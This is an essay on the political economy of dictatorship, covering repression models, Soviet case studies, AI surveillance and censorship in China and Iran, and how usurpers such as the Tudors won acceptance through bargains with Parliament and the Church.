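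How a ruler uses repression depends on what he wants. In "The Tinpot and the Totalitarian" (1990), Wintrobe described two extreme types. A *tinpot* wants to stay in office as cheaply as possible and spend what is left on palaces, Mercedes cars and Swiss bank accounts. A *totalitarian* wants as much power over the population as he can get. In his book *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998), Wintrobe counted Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines among the tinpots.

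Suppose, for simplicity, that power is loyalty multiplied by repression. A tinpot needs 100 units of power to survive and has 20 of loyalty, so he needs 5 of repression. If a good harvest raises loyalty to 25, he needs only 4 and keeps the savings. For a totalitarian in the same position, each unit of repression now yields 25 units of power instead of 20, so he buys more of it. If a slump cuts loyalty to 10, the tinpot has to double repression to 10. According to Times Higher Education's *Purge to succeed*, Wintrobe thought the Shah of Iran made the tinpot's classic error by relaxing repression as the economy got worse.

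A dictator can buy some loyalty as a firm does, by paying people more than they could earn elsewhere. A colonel who gets 3,000 crowns a month and could earn 1,000 outside the army loses 2,000 a month if the ruler dismisses him. According to Caplan's (1999) review of Wintrobe's book, Wintrobe argues that this works better for a dictator than for a firm, because someone who loses a government job in a dictatorship has few other places to go. Buying loyalty this way also fits La Boétie's description of a chain of people who profit from the tyrant's rule.

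Caplan doubts that a ruler can buy the loyalty of crowds. If a ruler builds a bridge, the people who hate him can cross it too, so nobody has a selfish reason to support him in return. Caplan thinks people mostly take political sides to express what they believe. If he is right, the ruler can pay his colonels for loyalty but needs something closer to legitimacy from everyone else. Caplan also questions Wintrobe's claim that China had not relaxed repression at all in almost two decades of growth, as Wintrobe's theory of totalitarians would predict. He points out that Mao's successors had sharply curtailed the terror of the Cultural Revolution.

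### When repression makes a ruler less safe

The dictator's dilemma seems to imply that a more repressive ruler is less secure. Gehlbach and colleagues built a model to check this. In it, a ruler is either popular or unpopular, and neither he nor the opposition knows which.

1. Both sides see a public sign of support, such as the behaviour of the crowd at a rally. A popular ruler always gets cheers. An unpopular one gets them with probability *q*, because of preference falsification. The more repressive the regime, the higher *q* is.
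2. The ruler decides whether to mobilise his security forces. If he does, he is sure to stay in power, but he has to pay for it. A more repressive regime can do it more cheaply, because the men are already trained and on the payroll.
3. The opposition decides whether to challenge him. A challenge succeeds only if he is unpopular and has not mobilised.

If the crowd jeers, both sides know that the ruler is unpopular, and he mobilises at once. The difficulty arises when it cheers.

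Suppose that power is worth 1 to either side, that the ruler has a 30 per cent chance of being popular, and that a challenge costs the opposition 0.5. A ruler who mobilises troops keeps his power and is left with *q* squared after paying for them. Of 100 such rulers in countries where *q* is 0.5, the 30 popular ones get cheers, and so do 35 of the 70 unpopular ones. Only 30 of the 65 rulers who hear cheers, or 46 per cent, are popular. The opposition therefore has a 54 per cent chance of winning, which is worth slightly more than the challenge costs, so it attacks. Mobilising would leave the ruler with 0.25, while doing nothing gives him a 46 per cent chance of keeping power, which is worth 0.46. He therefore takes the risk of doing nothing, and loses power 54 per cent of the time.

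| *q* | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What he keeps if he mobilises | What happens after cheers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 59% | 0.09 | The opposition does not attack, and he is safe without mobilising |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.25 | He gambles, and the opposition attacks |
| 0.8 | 35% | 0.64 | He mobilises, and the opposition does not attack |

With these numbers, the ruler is safe without mobilising if *q* is below about 0.43. He gambles if *q* is between about 0.43 and about 0.63, and always mobilises if it is higher.

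Wintrobe's conclusion therefore holds only up to the middle of the range. Of the 100 rulers, 35 lose power when *q* is 0.5, but none do when it is 0.8. The most repressive rulers lose money instead, because all 100 pay for troops even though 30 had nothing to fear.

A ruler's ignorance is also less dangerous in itself than Wintrobe suggested. When *q* is 0.3, two in five of the rulers who hear cheers are unpopular and don't know it. They are safe anyway, because the opposition doesn't know it either and thinks a challenge isn't worthwhile. A ruler gets into trouble when his opponents stop believing the cheers, whether or not he believes them.

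He can restore some of their belief by holding an election that he might lose. Suppose the 65 rulers who hear cheers when *q* is 0.5 each let a few real opponents stand and admit some observers, but cheat enough that an unpopular ruler wins six times out of seven. All 30 popular rulers win, and so do 30 of the 35 unpopular ones. Half of the winners are now popular, which is just enough to deter the opposition, so 60 of the 65 survive without calling out soldiers, instead of 30. The other five lose the vote and their office, as Augusto Pinochet did after a plebiscite in Chile. If the rulers cheated any more, a victory would no longer deter anyone. The election helps a ruler because he could have lost it, just as an honest bishop's blessing helps a king because the bishop could have refused.

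Elections can make such a ruler harsher or gentler, depending on how high his country's police and prisons could push *q*. If the limit were 0.7, he would do best to stop at 0.43 without elections but go to about 0.67 with them, because a win at the polls would protect him from the extra doubt. If the limit were 0.83, he would go to that limit without elections, because mobilising would then take little effort, but would stop at 0.67 with them.

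### Fear that lasts as long as the threat

The people in this model who cheer a ruler they dislike would presumably stop if they were not afraid. In *Mass Repression and Political Loyalty*, Rozenas and Zhukov (2019) looked for this effect in Ukraine, where Moscow gained and lost the ability to punish people several times in eighty years.

The famine of 1932 to 1934 killed more than three million people in Soviet Ukraine, about a tenth of the population. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended it. But when the harvest failed, his officials went door to door taking food and livestock, cut off supplies to villages that had missed their grain quotas, and stopped peasants from leaving to look for food. Survivors blamed the state, and over 70 per cent of Ukrainians now regard the famine as genocide.

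Rozenas and Zhukov compared 386 districts. Officials may have been harshest where people were already hostile to Moscow, so a link between famine deaths and later hostility would not by itself show that the famine caused the hostility. They therefore used only the differences in deaths that they could trace to unusual weather in 1931 and 1932, which had nothing to do with anyone's politics. Bad weather might still have affected later politics in another way, such as by making a district poorer, so they also looked at western Ukraine. It had similar weather but no famine, because the Soviet Union did not yet rule it, and the weather there did not have the same relationship with later politics.

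The table gives their estimates of how doubling a district's famine deaths affected its opposition to Moscow. The estimates are in standard deviations, which measure how much districts typically differ from one another.

| Period | Sign of opposition | Could Moscow punish it? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941–44 | Few camps of pro-Soviet partisans | Mostly not, because Germany occupied Ukraine | +0.77 |
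| 1946–58 | Votes against the only candidate | Yes | −0.45 |
| 1987–91 | Anti-Soviet protests | Only now and then | +0.45 |
| 2002–14 | Votes against pro-Russian parties and candidates | No | +0.36 |
| 2009–13 | Protests under the pro-Russian president Viktor Yanukovych | No | +0.50 |

The districts that suffered most from the famine gave Moscow the least help when it was weak and the fewest hostile votes when it was strong. Some of this change could arise because voting and sheltering partisans carry different risks. But the effect also reversed during the war, when the measure stayed the same. In 1941, partisans had the most trouble in the famine districts. The difference shrank as the war turned against Germany, and by 1944, as the Red Army and the secret police were returning, partisans met less opposition there than elsewhere.

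The two results on protest are less secure than the others. When Rozenas and Zhukov compared districts directly, without using the weather, famine deaths had almost no relationship with protest. They suggest that some unmeasured difference between districts may have hidden the relationship. A 2017 survey of 1,246 people in eastern Ukraine gives the protest results some independent support. People who had lost relatives in the famine were more opposed to the pro-Russian armed groups there, except in the towns those groups had recently held longest, for about 90 days.

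More than fifty years passed between the famine and the protests of the late 1980s. For most of that time, people in the worst-hit districts did as Moscow wanted, and their votes made them look unusually loyal. The Soviet government had forced people there to obey, but even those too young to remember the famine had not come to accept its rule.

### Soldiers who do what they are told

A government also needs people to do things it can't easily force them to do. In *Fighting for Tyranny*, Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022) asked how Stalin's terror affected the men who had to fight for him a few years later. They compiled records of 11.6 million Red Army soldiers born in Soviet Russia and measured each man's exposure to terror by the number of prewar political arrests within 10 kilometres of his birthplace.

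They expected the terror to affect soldiers in two opposite ways. A man who has seen the police take his neighbours may be less willing to fight for the state, but he is also readier to believe that it will shoot him if he runs. Fear should mainly reduce desertion, and resentment should mainly reduce the number of soldiers who do more than their orders require.

To test this, Rozenas and colleagues compared soldiers born in the same 25-kilometre-wide square of countryside. They also compared soldiers born near a regional border, on the side where the local police chief had been unusually harsh, with soldiers born just across it. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between soldiers whose birthplace had 32 arrests nearby and those whose birthplace had none.

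| Outcome | Share of all soldiers | Same square | Across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21% | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 26% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Medal for bravery | 18% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

Soldiers from places with more arrests were more likely to fight until they were killed and less likely to win a medal. The evidence that fewer of them fled is weaker, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance. If, as Levi suggests, rulers get willing effort only from people who accept them, we would expect fewer medals, but perhaps not more deaths.

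Rozenas and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that the army used these men as cannon fodder and refused them medals they had earned. But the pattern also appeared among soldiers serving in the same unit at the same time, and commanders' files did not show how many people the police had arrested in each soldier's home village.

In the Ukrainian study, by contrast, Rozenas and Zhukov found that soldiers from the famine districts were somewhat more likely to desert, surrender or go missing, and less likely to be killed or wounded, though both estimates could be due to chance. When Rozenas and colleagues added soldiers born in Ukraine to their own sample, their conclusions did not change, although the arrest records there are sparser and less reliable. Still, a famine that killed a tenth of the population may have left more resentment than fear. Terror seems to have given Stalin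 obedient soldiers in Russia, but it might not do so everywhere.

### What enforcers charge

In the model of the cheering crowd, a ruler who mobilises always survives. But real security forces have to decide whether to turn up, and as Hume pointed out, nobody can force all of them at once.

The more likely a regime is to fall, the larger the bonus the ruler must promise the police to defend it. Suppose a policeman expects to lose 400 crowns, counting the risk of prison, if he defends the regime and it falls. If he stays at home, he neither gains nor loses. He will collect the bonus only if the regime survives. When the regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling, a promise of a little over 21 crowns is enough to bring him out. At 50 per cent he wants more than 400 crowns, and at 80 per cent more than 1,600. The ruler could pay in advance, but then the policeman could take the money and stay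 at home.

A greater threat to a regime makes its enforcers more expensive, and at some point people stop believing that the ruler can afford to carry out his threats. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues named this the "punisher's dilemma", as Gehlbach and colleagues recount. Repression is therefore cheap while few people challenge the ruler, but becomes very expensive when his rule depends on it. The Romanian army changed sides the day after Ceaușescu's speech.

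A ruler can reduce this risk by breaking up groups whose members might desert him together. Wintrobe distinguished followers' loyalty to the dictator from their loyalty to one another, which they can use to enrich themselves at his expense. He argued that Stalin's purges of the Communist Party were ruthless but not irrational. They replaced veteran revolutionaries, who were loyal to the party or to one another, with men who owed everything to Stalin. Stalin also purged the army's officers, and Rozenas and colleagues give this as one reason the army performed terribly when Germany invaded in 1941.

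### Loyal advisers and able ones

Stalin's replacement of good officers with safe ones is an example of a general problem. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) try to explain why experienced dictators make disastrous decisions that better-informed subordinates could have warned them against. They argue that a frightened ruler may sensibly prefer advisers who know less.

In one model, a ruler falls if he is vulnerable and fails to take costly precautions. He appoints an adviser to tell him when he needs them. An adviser who sees danger can report it and collect his wage, or keep quiet and hope for a reward from the opposition. If he keeps quiet and the ruler survives, the ruler finds out and punishes him.

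Suppose that the wage is 10, the punishment costs the adviser 40, and the ruler is vulnerable 30 per cent of the time.

- An adviser who is always right knows that the ruler will fall without his warning, so he will keep quiet for any reward above 10.
- An adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time wants at least 23.
- An adviser who is right only 60 per cent of the time wants at least 88. Even when he sees danger it is probably a false alarm, and he would then be punished for nothing.

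The dull adviser is loyal because he can't tell when it is safe to be disloyal, not because he is more honourable than the clever one. But even he becomes easier to tempt as the ruler weakens. If the ruler is vulnerable 60 per cent of the time instead of 30, the reward that would make the dull adviser keep quiet drops from 88 to 32.

Repression makes a ruler's choice between competent and loyal subordinates worse because it raises what he stands to lose. If he has killed his opponents, whoever overthrows him has good reason to kill him too. He then fears losing office so much that he will give up a great deal of competence for a little more loyalty. Egorov and Sonin think this is how a ruler who began with brilliant people around him can end up surrounded by flatterers and bodyguards. They report that Vladimir Putin has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards,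 and that before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine he ignored experts who did not support it.

The invasion fits this account well, but the other examples, such as Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in 1982 and Saddam Hussein's attack on Kuwait, are weaker evidence because Egorov and Sonin picked them for having turned out badly. A list of disasters doesn't show how often repressive rulers get decent advice, and elected governments make terrible mistakes too. Egorov and Sonin mention that the United States badly underestimated the cost of invading Iraq in 2003. They do cite several studies that found rulers choosing loyalty over ability. They also discuss Francisco Franco, who brought able economists into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, some twenty years into his rule. Franco had greatly reduced repression by then, so his case may support the theory after all.

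### Why repressive rulers often last

Despite these costs, many repressive rulers last a long time. Stalin and Franco died in office, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948. Ceaușescu had been in power for twenty-four years when the crowd jeered him.

This is much less of a problem for the models than for the claim that the dictator's dilemma makes repressive regimes fall quickly. The harshest rulers in the model by Gehlbach and colleagues never fall, and Wintrobe's dictators survive by buying the loyalty of the people they need most. Both accounts imply that a repressive ruler has to spend more to keep the same order, as the resented tax collector did, and has to keep spending. The Ukrainian evidence suggests that old resentments can return if he stops. None of this lets anyone predict when he will fall.

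Other people also bear much of the cost. Debs (2010), in *Economic theories of dictatorship*, observes that many long-lived dictators have presided over troubled economies, and argues that some may have survived because growth was poor. Dictators usually lose power to members of their own governments, and a minister who ran the economy well would be an obvious choice for the opposition to support. Rulers in Mughal India, the Ottoman Empire and Mobutu's Zaire prevented this by moving officials from post to post before they achieved anything, which made the rulers safer but the population poorer.

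Comparing how long harsh and mild rulers last would not show how much repression harms them. Rulers with many enemies have more reason to be harsh, so if harsh rulers fell sooner, their enemies might be the cause. If they lasted longer, they still might not be secure enough to stop repressing people. Debs notes that dictators are much more likely than elected leaders to face exile, prison or death after they leave office. A man in that position can't retire when ruling becomes too expensive, and he will spend nearly everything the country has to stay in power.

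## Does AI surveillance free a ruler from the dictator's dilemma?

A ruler who can't believe the crowds that cheer him, and who has chosen loyal but dull advisers, might hope to learn the truth from AI. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that the wish to concentrate all information and power in one place handicapped twentieth-century dictatorships, but that AI may make it an advantage. Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, disagrees, but recounts the argument because so many people believe it.

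Part of the case that AI frees a ruler from the dilemma is that a machine can read every post in the country, so surveillance needs fewer people. Margaret Roberts, a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* that governments used to struggle to recruit, train and supervise enough people to watch everyone else.

AI surveillance can also use signals that people don't think to falsify. A man who claps at a rally knows someone may be watching, but he may not consider that his television records how soon he switched off the president's speech, or that his phone records a search for foreign visas.

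Machines are also unlikely to change sides. Police officers may have relatives in the crowd they are told to control, and they demand bigger bonuses when the regime is about to fall. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that AI could remove a limit on repression, since the people who now carry out a dictator's orders often refuse to go beyond a certain point.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

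The best evidence that AI helps a government control its population comes from Chinese police purchases. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts. In one contract, a city police department ordered a facial-recognition system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

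When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police departments that bought the technology hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new officers had desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if the cameras caused the protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore identified weather conditions in which local unrest was more likely to break out when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and checked whether such weather had less effect in prefectures whose police already owned more facial recognition.

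When police had bought one standard deviation more AI surveillance software, weather that favors protest added a quarter fewer incidents than it otherwise would have. The reduction was about half when they had also bought more high-resolution cameras. Cameras without the software made no difference.

Police forces did not get the technology at random, so those that bought it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect on unrest when other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, bought facial recognition. This makes it less likely that the result only reflects well-run places having both more technology and less unrest. The main estimate is only borderline significant in its simplest version. Beraja and colleagues also say that China does not owe its stability mainly to AI.

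Fewer protests are good for a ruler, but they don't make him better informed. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument that news of local unrest helps the central government learn what local officials would rather hide. If facial recognition keeps angry villagers at home, the ruler may lose one of his few reliable sources of information.

### Frightened people make poor training data

The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that repression makes AI worse at serving a repressive government. He called this the "digital dictator's dilemma" in an earlier abstract, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*

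A censorship model learns from examples of posts that censors consider sensitive or harmless. If people are too frightened to write sensitive posts, the model has few of them to learn from. When a crisis comes and people suddenly write what they think, it fails to recognise those posts as sensitive.

Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and a model that a Chinese social media company had used to score posts for political sensitivity. He found that AI censored less accurately after more censorship and repression, and that the loss of accuracy was greater in a crisis. According to Farrell, giving the model more censored data hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which China's censors did not control, improved its accuracy significantly.

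Yang tested how well a machine deletes posts, whereas the dictator's dilemma is about how accurately a ruler can judge his support. The two are closely related, because a model that doesn't recognise an angry post can't count it either.

The Twitter result also suggests a way out for the ruler, though perhaps only a partial one. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that people on Weibo use coded expressions that may not resemble anything on Western platforms. Developers of large language models already use text from many countries, so their models may know more forbidden opinions than the one Yang tested. But most Chinese text comes from censored sites. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* (2024), Yang compares Baidu Baike, a government-backed online encyclopedia with over 27 million entries, with the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which has 1.3 million and is blocked in China. In *Censorship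 of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Roberts found that language software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with very different adjectives from software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia.

### How suspicious is suspicious enough?

Even a model with good data makes mistakes, and a ruler has to choose which kind he prefers. Software that scores people for risk needs a threshold above which the police act. If it is low, they punish many innocent people, who resent it, and if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the "calibration dilemma" and expect regimes to tighten control until people protest, then loosen it abruptly.

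The main example is China's health code, a phone app that gave people a green, yellow or red status during the Covid pandemic. The colour could determine whether someone could travel or even leave home. A red code put some people in quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. That November, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against the lockdowns. The government eased its restrictions on 7 December and detained some of the protesters.

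Anastasopoulos and Lian also discuss Iran, which installed AI-driven street cameras after the 2022 protests to detect women who broke its dress code. Many women kept breaking it. In January 2026, millions demonstrated across all 31 provinces. The regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and Anastasopoulos and Lian say the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

These cases have less to do with thresholds than their account suggests. The Henan officials turned the codes red on purpose, so a more accurate app would not have helped the depositors. The lockdowns confined healthy people as a matter of policy. In Iran, women who walk bareheaded down a main street aren't hiding from anyone. The difficulty was that too many women did it, and when the crowds came out, the government still needed men willing to shoot. But both cases do show that a ruler can identify people without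 controlling them.

### Ten opponents in a million

A stronger argument for the calibration dilemma is that real opponents are rare. Suppose ten people in a million threaten the regime, and a screening program flags 99 per cent of opponents and clears 99 per cent of everyone else. It will probably flag all ten opponents, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is therefore an opponent. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, and that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach".

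But the ruler can screen people again. Suppose a second program is just as accurate and makes its mistakes independently of the first, perhaps because it uses bank records instead of phone records. If the police pursue only people whom every program flags, the number of people they pursue falls quickly.

| Independent screens | Opponents flagged | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are opponents |
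|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two | 9.8 | 100 | 9% |
| Three | 9.7 | 1 | 91% |

The argument therefore depends on the programs making the same mistakes, and they often will. A student writing a thesis on revolutions buys suspicious books, visits suspicious websites and telephones suspicious people. If half of the 10,000 innocent people have harmless habits like these that every program flags, about 5,000 of them will still be on the list after the second and third screens. More capable AI might detect the thesis, but it might also fail in the same way as the earlier programs, especially if its developers trained it on the same police files.

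The argument also depends on how much work it takes to follow up an alarm. If each one takes a detective a day, 10,000 alarms will occupy 40 detectives for a year of 250 working days. A language model might read the same people's messages in an afternoon for very little money. It would make mistakes, but the police could use its verdicts to decide whom to investigate properly. People who never learn that they were checked can't resent it, so most of the backlash should come from those whom the police question, detain or confine, and from their relatives.

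Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication in China, told Truex that Chinese officials have reason to tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing a real opponent. She thinks the backlash depends on how much of the population the mistakes affect. Covid lockdowns disrupted the lives of a large share of the Chinese public, whereas mistakes affecting 10,000 people in a population of a million would reach only 1 per cent. Roberts added that more accurate surveillance might create less backlash, which would make the surveillance stronger.

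Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that, with the same evidence, a ruler can miss fewer opponents only by flagging more innocent people, and vice versa. But there is no mathematical minimum for either error. In a population of a million with ten opponents, a program that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 100,000 would produce about ten false alarms.

Their better reasons for expecting a limit concern people's behaviour. Opponents learn what the police look for and stop doing it, and programs that rely on phones can't track one who leaves hers at home. A revolution also needs people who are not yet opponents. In Granovetter's crowd, the person with a threshold of 2 isn't plotting anything and may not know he would ever join. A program could perhaps guess that he's the type to join, but he has no plan for it to detect.

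### Counting the discontented

A ruler who only wants to know how many people are discontented, not which ones, avoids the problem of rarity. Suppose 40 per cent of the population is discontented, the rest are content, and a program labels 80 per cent of each group correctly. It labels 44 per cent of the population as discontented, 32 per cent correctly and 12 per cent wrongly. Those labels would be a terrible basis for arrests, but a ruler who knows the program's error rates can use them to calculate the true figure of 40 per cent.

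Now suppose that people become more frightened and careful, so that the program recognises only half of the discontented. It labels 32 per cent of people as discontented. The ruler doesn't know that the error rate has changed, so he calculates that only 20 per cent are discontented and concludes that his new police chief has made him popular.

Watching more people would not correct this, because fear biases all the results in the same direction. To measure the error rate, the ruler would have to know what some people really think, and frightened people won't tell him. Visa searches and television habits may reflect people's views better than speeches do, but he would still need to know some people's real views to interpret them. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people change their behaviour once they know the authorities use it to judge their views.

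The officials who report what cameras record can also distort the results to protect their careers. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a local official may suppress alerts if his superiors demand stability, or inflate them if they demand vigilance.

Authoritarian governments have older ways of learning about discontent, such as the petition systems and officials-only opinion polls that Farrell mentions. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) describes how China makes some information slow or difficult to reach instead of banning it, which lets the central government keep using the internet to monitor opinion. These methods work by leaving people some room to complain. An accurate secret poll would be very useful to a harsh but popular ruler, who could stop paying for troops he doesn't need.

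Recent reports on language models mostly describe their use in finding posts to delete and people to watch. ASPI's *The party's AI* (2025), from an Australian research institute, describes Chinese authorities using them to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. AI News' *Leaked Dataset Reveals China Is Using AI to Scale Online Censorship* summarises a TechCrunch report on more than 133,000 labelled examples from an unsecured server. The topics included pollution, labour disputes and rural poverty, which a government would also want to know about if it were trying to find out why people were angry. According to *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026), party committees and government agencies pay private firms to monitor and manage online opinion, in an industry worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A digest by the campaign group Human Rights in China (HRIC,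 2026) reports that Chinese companies are developing tools to profile individuals and predict what they will do, though firms that sell predictions have a reason to exaggerate how good they are.

Chatbots could give a government something closer to a poll, because people may tell a chatbot things they would not tell a pollster. But Chinese law requires chatbots to censor political content. When Pan was using the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to plan a visit to the Great Wall, the conversation turned to Mao Zedong and the whole exchange disappeared, including the ticket prices. A government that makes chatbots avoid politics will learn less from them about its citizens' political views.

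### Watching people and winning them over

Surveillance is most useful to a ruler for finding particular people. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and want to locate him. It measures discontent less reliably, and watching people can't make them believe in a ruler's right to rule. At best, surveillance helps a ruler gain legitimacy indirectly. If a governor learns from private messages that villagers are furious about their polluted river, he can have it cleaned, and they may think better of him.

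People may also value surveillance itself. Roberts says that facial recognition has considerable support in China because people want less crime. Such support can be as sincere as the patients' praise for the governor's hospital. Roberts warns that the authorities can then use the same system against political opponents.

Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that much of AI's power over people comes from their belief that it sees everything, which makes them censor themselves even where nobody is watching. They call this a bluff and expect it to fail when people see the system make mistakes. A system that really did see everything wouldn't depend on a bluff, but people would still be obeying out of fear, as they did in the Ukrainian famine districts.

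## How have conquerors and usurpers turned force into accepted rule?

Some rulers who took power with an army have won acceptance as well as fearful obedience. William, Duke of Normandy, took England in 1066 after its king died fighting him. Every English monarch since has been his descendant, and their subjects came to regard the family as rightful rulers.

### A bargain over recognition

Greif and Rubin argue that conquerors and usurpers who gain acceptance do so through a bargain. A ruler with a weak claim asks a legitimating agent to recognise him or approve his policies, and in return the agent gets a say in the ruler's decisions.

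Suppose a country owes its king 10 million crowns in tax. A usurper whom few people accept could collect 4 million alone, while the old king's eldest son could collect 8 million. Either would collect 9 million if parliament approved the tax, but in return parliament wants road repairs that cost 2 million. The deal would leave either ruler with 7 million, so the usurper should accept it and the heir should refuse.

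Soldiers or a silver mine can free a ruler from the need to bargain, just as a good hereditary claim can. If the usurper's army could collect the 8 million by force, he would have no reason to bargain. Greif and Rubin therefore expect a ruler to cooperate with a powerful agent, such as a parliament, when he is short of both legitimacy and money, and to clash with it when he has plenty of either. They add that asking the agent for recognition makes it stronger. The usurper's grandson may have a good hereditary claim, but he will also face a parliament that is used to being asked for recognition.

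An agent such as a parliament needs some protection against a ruler who takes what it gives him and breaks his promise. Parliament can take back its approval, unlike a chest of silver, and people may then stop paying the tax.

Eric Chaney's study of Egypt between the twelfth and fourteenth centuries, which Greif and Rubin cite, supports this account. When the Nile rose much too high or too little, people went hungry and their rulers could not afford to help them. In those years, rulers were much less likely to replace the religious authorities. Sultans also gave in to the head judge's demands for measures against prostitution, hashish and beer. Rulers don't control the Nile, so the more pious sultans are unlikely to have ruled in the bad years just by chance.

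### The Tudors and Parliament

Henry Tudor became King Henry VII of England in 1485, when his army defeated and killed Richard III at Bosworth. The crown normally passed to the last king's eldest lawful son, but Henry's claim came through his mother, from a line that had begun outside marriage, and his father's family was Welsh. He married an earlier king's daughter so that their children would have a better claim than he did. Rivals still troubled him for some twenty years, including Perkin Warbeck, who claimed to be one of the two young princes whom Richard was widely believed to have murdered.

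Henry VII first turned to the pope, who in 1486 confirmed his title and threatened to excommunicate anyone who rebelled. Clergy read the message aloud in English parishes. The Church got political influence in return. Senior churchmen served as Lord Chancellor and Keeper of the Privy Seal, two of the highest posts in the government, almost continuously until 1529.

This arrangement lasted until Henry VIII wanted an annulment that the pope would not approve. By 1527 Henry had decided that his wife, Catherine of Aragon, would not give him a son. The pope delayed, perhaps because Catherine's nephew, the Emperor Charles V, objected. Henry broke with Rome, made himself head of the English Church and got his annulment. But he had lost his legitimating agent, and his own bishops could not fully replace it because people knew that they depended on him.

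Henry VIII asked Parliament to approve each step of the break with Rome, so it began to legislate on religion, royal marriages and the succession, which it had seldom or never done before. It had passed about 8 acts a year in the first two decades of his reign, but from 1529 it passed about 31 a year and sat on 14 per cent of days instead of 5. Laws now carried the statement that they were made by the authority of Parliament, of which the king was one part. When officers in London arrested a member over a debt and refused to release him, Henry took Parliament's side. The Tudors also gave many more towns the right to elect members.

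The events of 1553 suggest how much Parliament's approval had come to matter. The dying Edward VI named his cousin Lady Jane Grey as his successor. The royal council proclaimed her queen, and her father-in-law controlled the Tower of London and had troops. Her rival was Edward's half-sister Mary. One act of Parliament had declared Mary illegitimate, but a later one had nevertheless placed her next in line. Jane's supporters deserted her within two weeks. Many people may simply have preferred a daughter of Henry VIII, but Mary's claim, unlike Jane's, also rested on an act of Parliament.

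Mary I wanted to restore the Catholic Church, whose monasteries had owned a great deal of land until Henry VIII confiscated it. The Crown had since sold much of that land, often cheaply, to landowners, who dominated Parliament. She was able to restore Catholicism only by letting them keep the land.

### Did Parliament's army matter more?

Most social scientists give soldiers more of the credit for limiting the English Crown. In 1989 the economist Douglass North and the political scientist Barry Weingast argued that kings began to keep their promises to taxpayers and lenders because Parliament had shown it could remove a king. Parliament's armies had beaten Charles I in the Civil Wars of the 1640s, and James II had lost his throne in 1688.

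Greif and Rubin think these conflicts were about legitimacy. Charles I, the heir in the tax example, had an excellent hereditary claim, and he tried to govern for eleven years without the Parliament that his weaker predecessors had built up. He raised money through royal levies with medieval precedents, such as ship money, but many of his subjects thought only Parliament could now impose such charges.

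Two facts favour this view. The share of newcomers in the House of Commons was highest around the time of the break with Rome, and fell after the Civil Wars and after 1688. If military victory had brought new people to power, many new families should have entered the Commons after the wars. Oliver Cromwell also had the strongest army in the country but could not found a lasting government, and Parliament brought back the monarchy less than two years after he died.

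But the Tudor bargain did not stop Charles from ignoring Parliament for eleven years, and it eventually took an army to stop him. The two explanations are compatible. The Tudors made England hard to govern without Parliament, and the wars showed that a king who tried could be stopped by force.

Parliament was also less free under Henry VIII than this story may suggest. As every member knew, he had executed Bishop John Fisher and his own former chancellor, Thomas More, for refusing to accept him as head of the Church. Parliament did sometimes reject his bills, so its approval had some value, though perhaps less than an honest endorsement.

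### Four other seizures of power

The table compares four other rulers who took power by force and then sought recognition. The last column shows roughly how long it took until serious attempts to undo the seizure ended, or until the conquered were willing to fight for their new rulers.

| Ruler | What he seized | Who recognised him | What he conceded | Time to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustus | The Roman state, by 30 BC | The Senate | Offices and provinces for senators | About 40 years |
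| Pepin | The Frankish throne, in 751 | The pope, bishops and nobles | Military help and land for the pope | About 3 years |
| William I | England, in 1066 | The Archbishop of York, later the pope's envoys | A promise to keep the old laws | About 20 years |
| The Qing emperors | China, from 1644 | Chinese scholars and officials | A share of government posts | About 40 years |

Pepin won acceptance fastest, probably because he had the least to change. His family had run the Frankish kingdom for two generations on behalf of the Merovingian kings, who by then did very little. According to the Frankish royal annals, he asked Pope Zachary whether it was right for a king to have no power, and Zachary replied that the man with the power should be called king. Pepin sent the last Merovingian to a monastery. The next pope, Stephen II, needed help against the Lombards, who were threatening Rome. He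 crossed the Alps to anoint Pepin and his sons, and Pepin invaded Italy twice and gave the pope the territory he captured.

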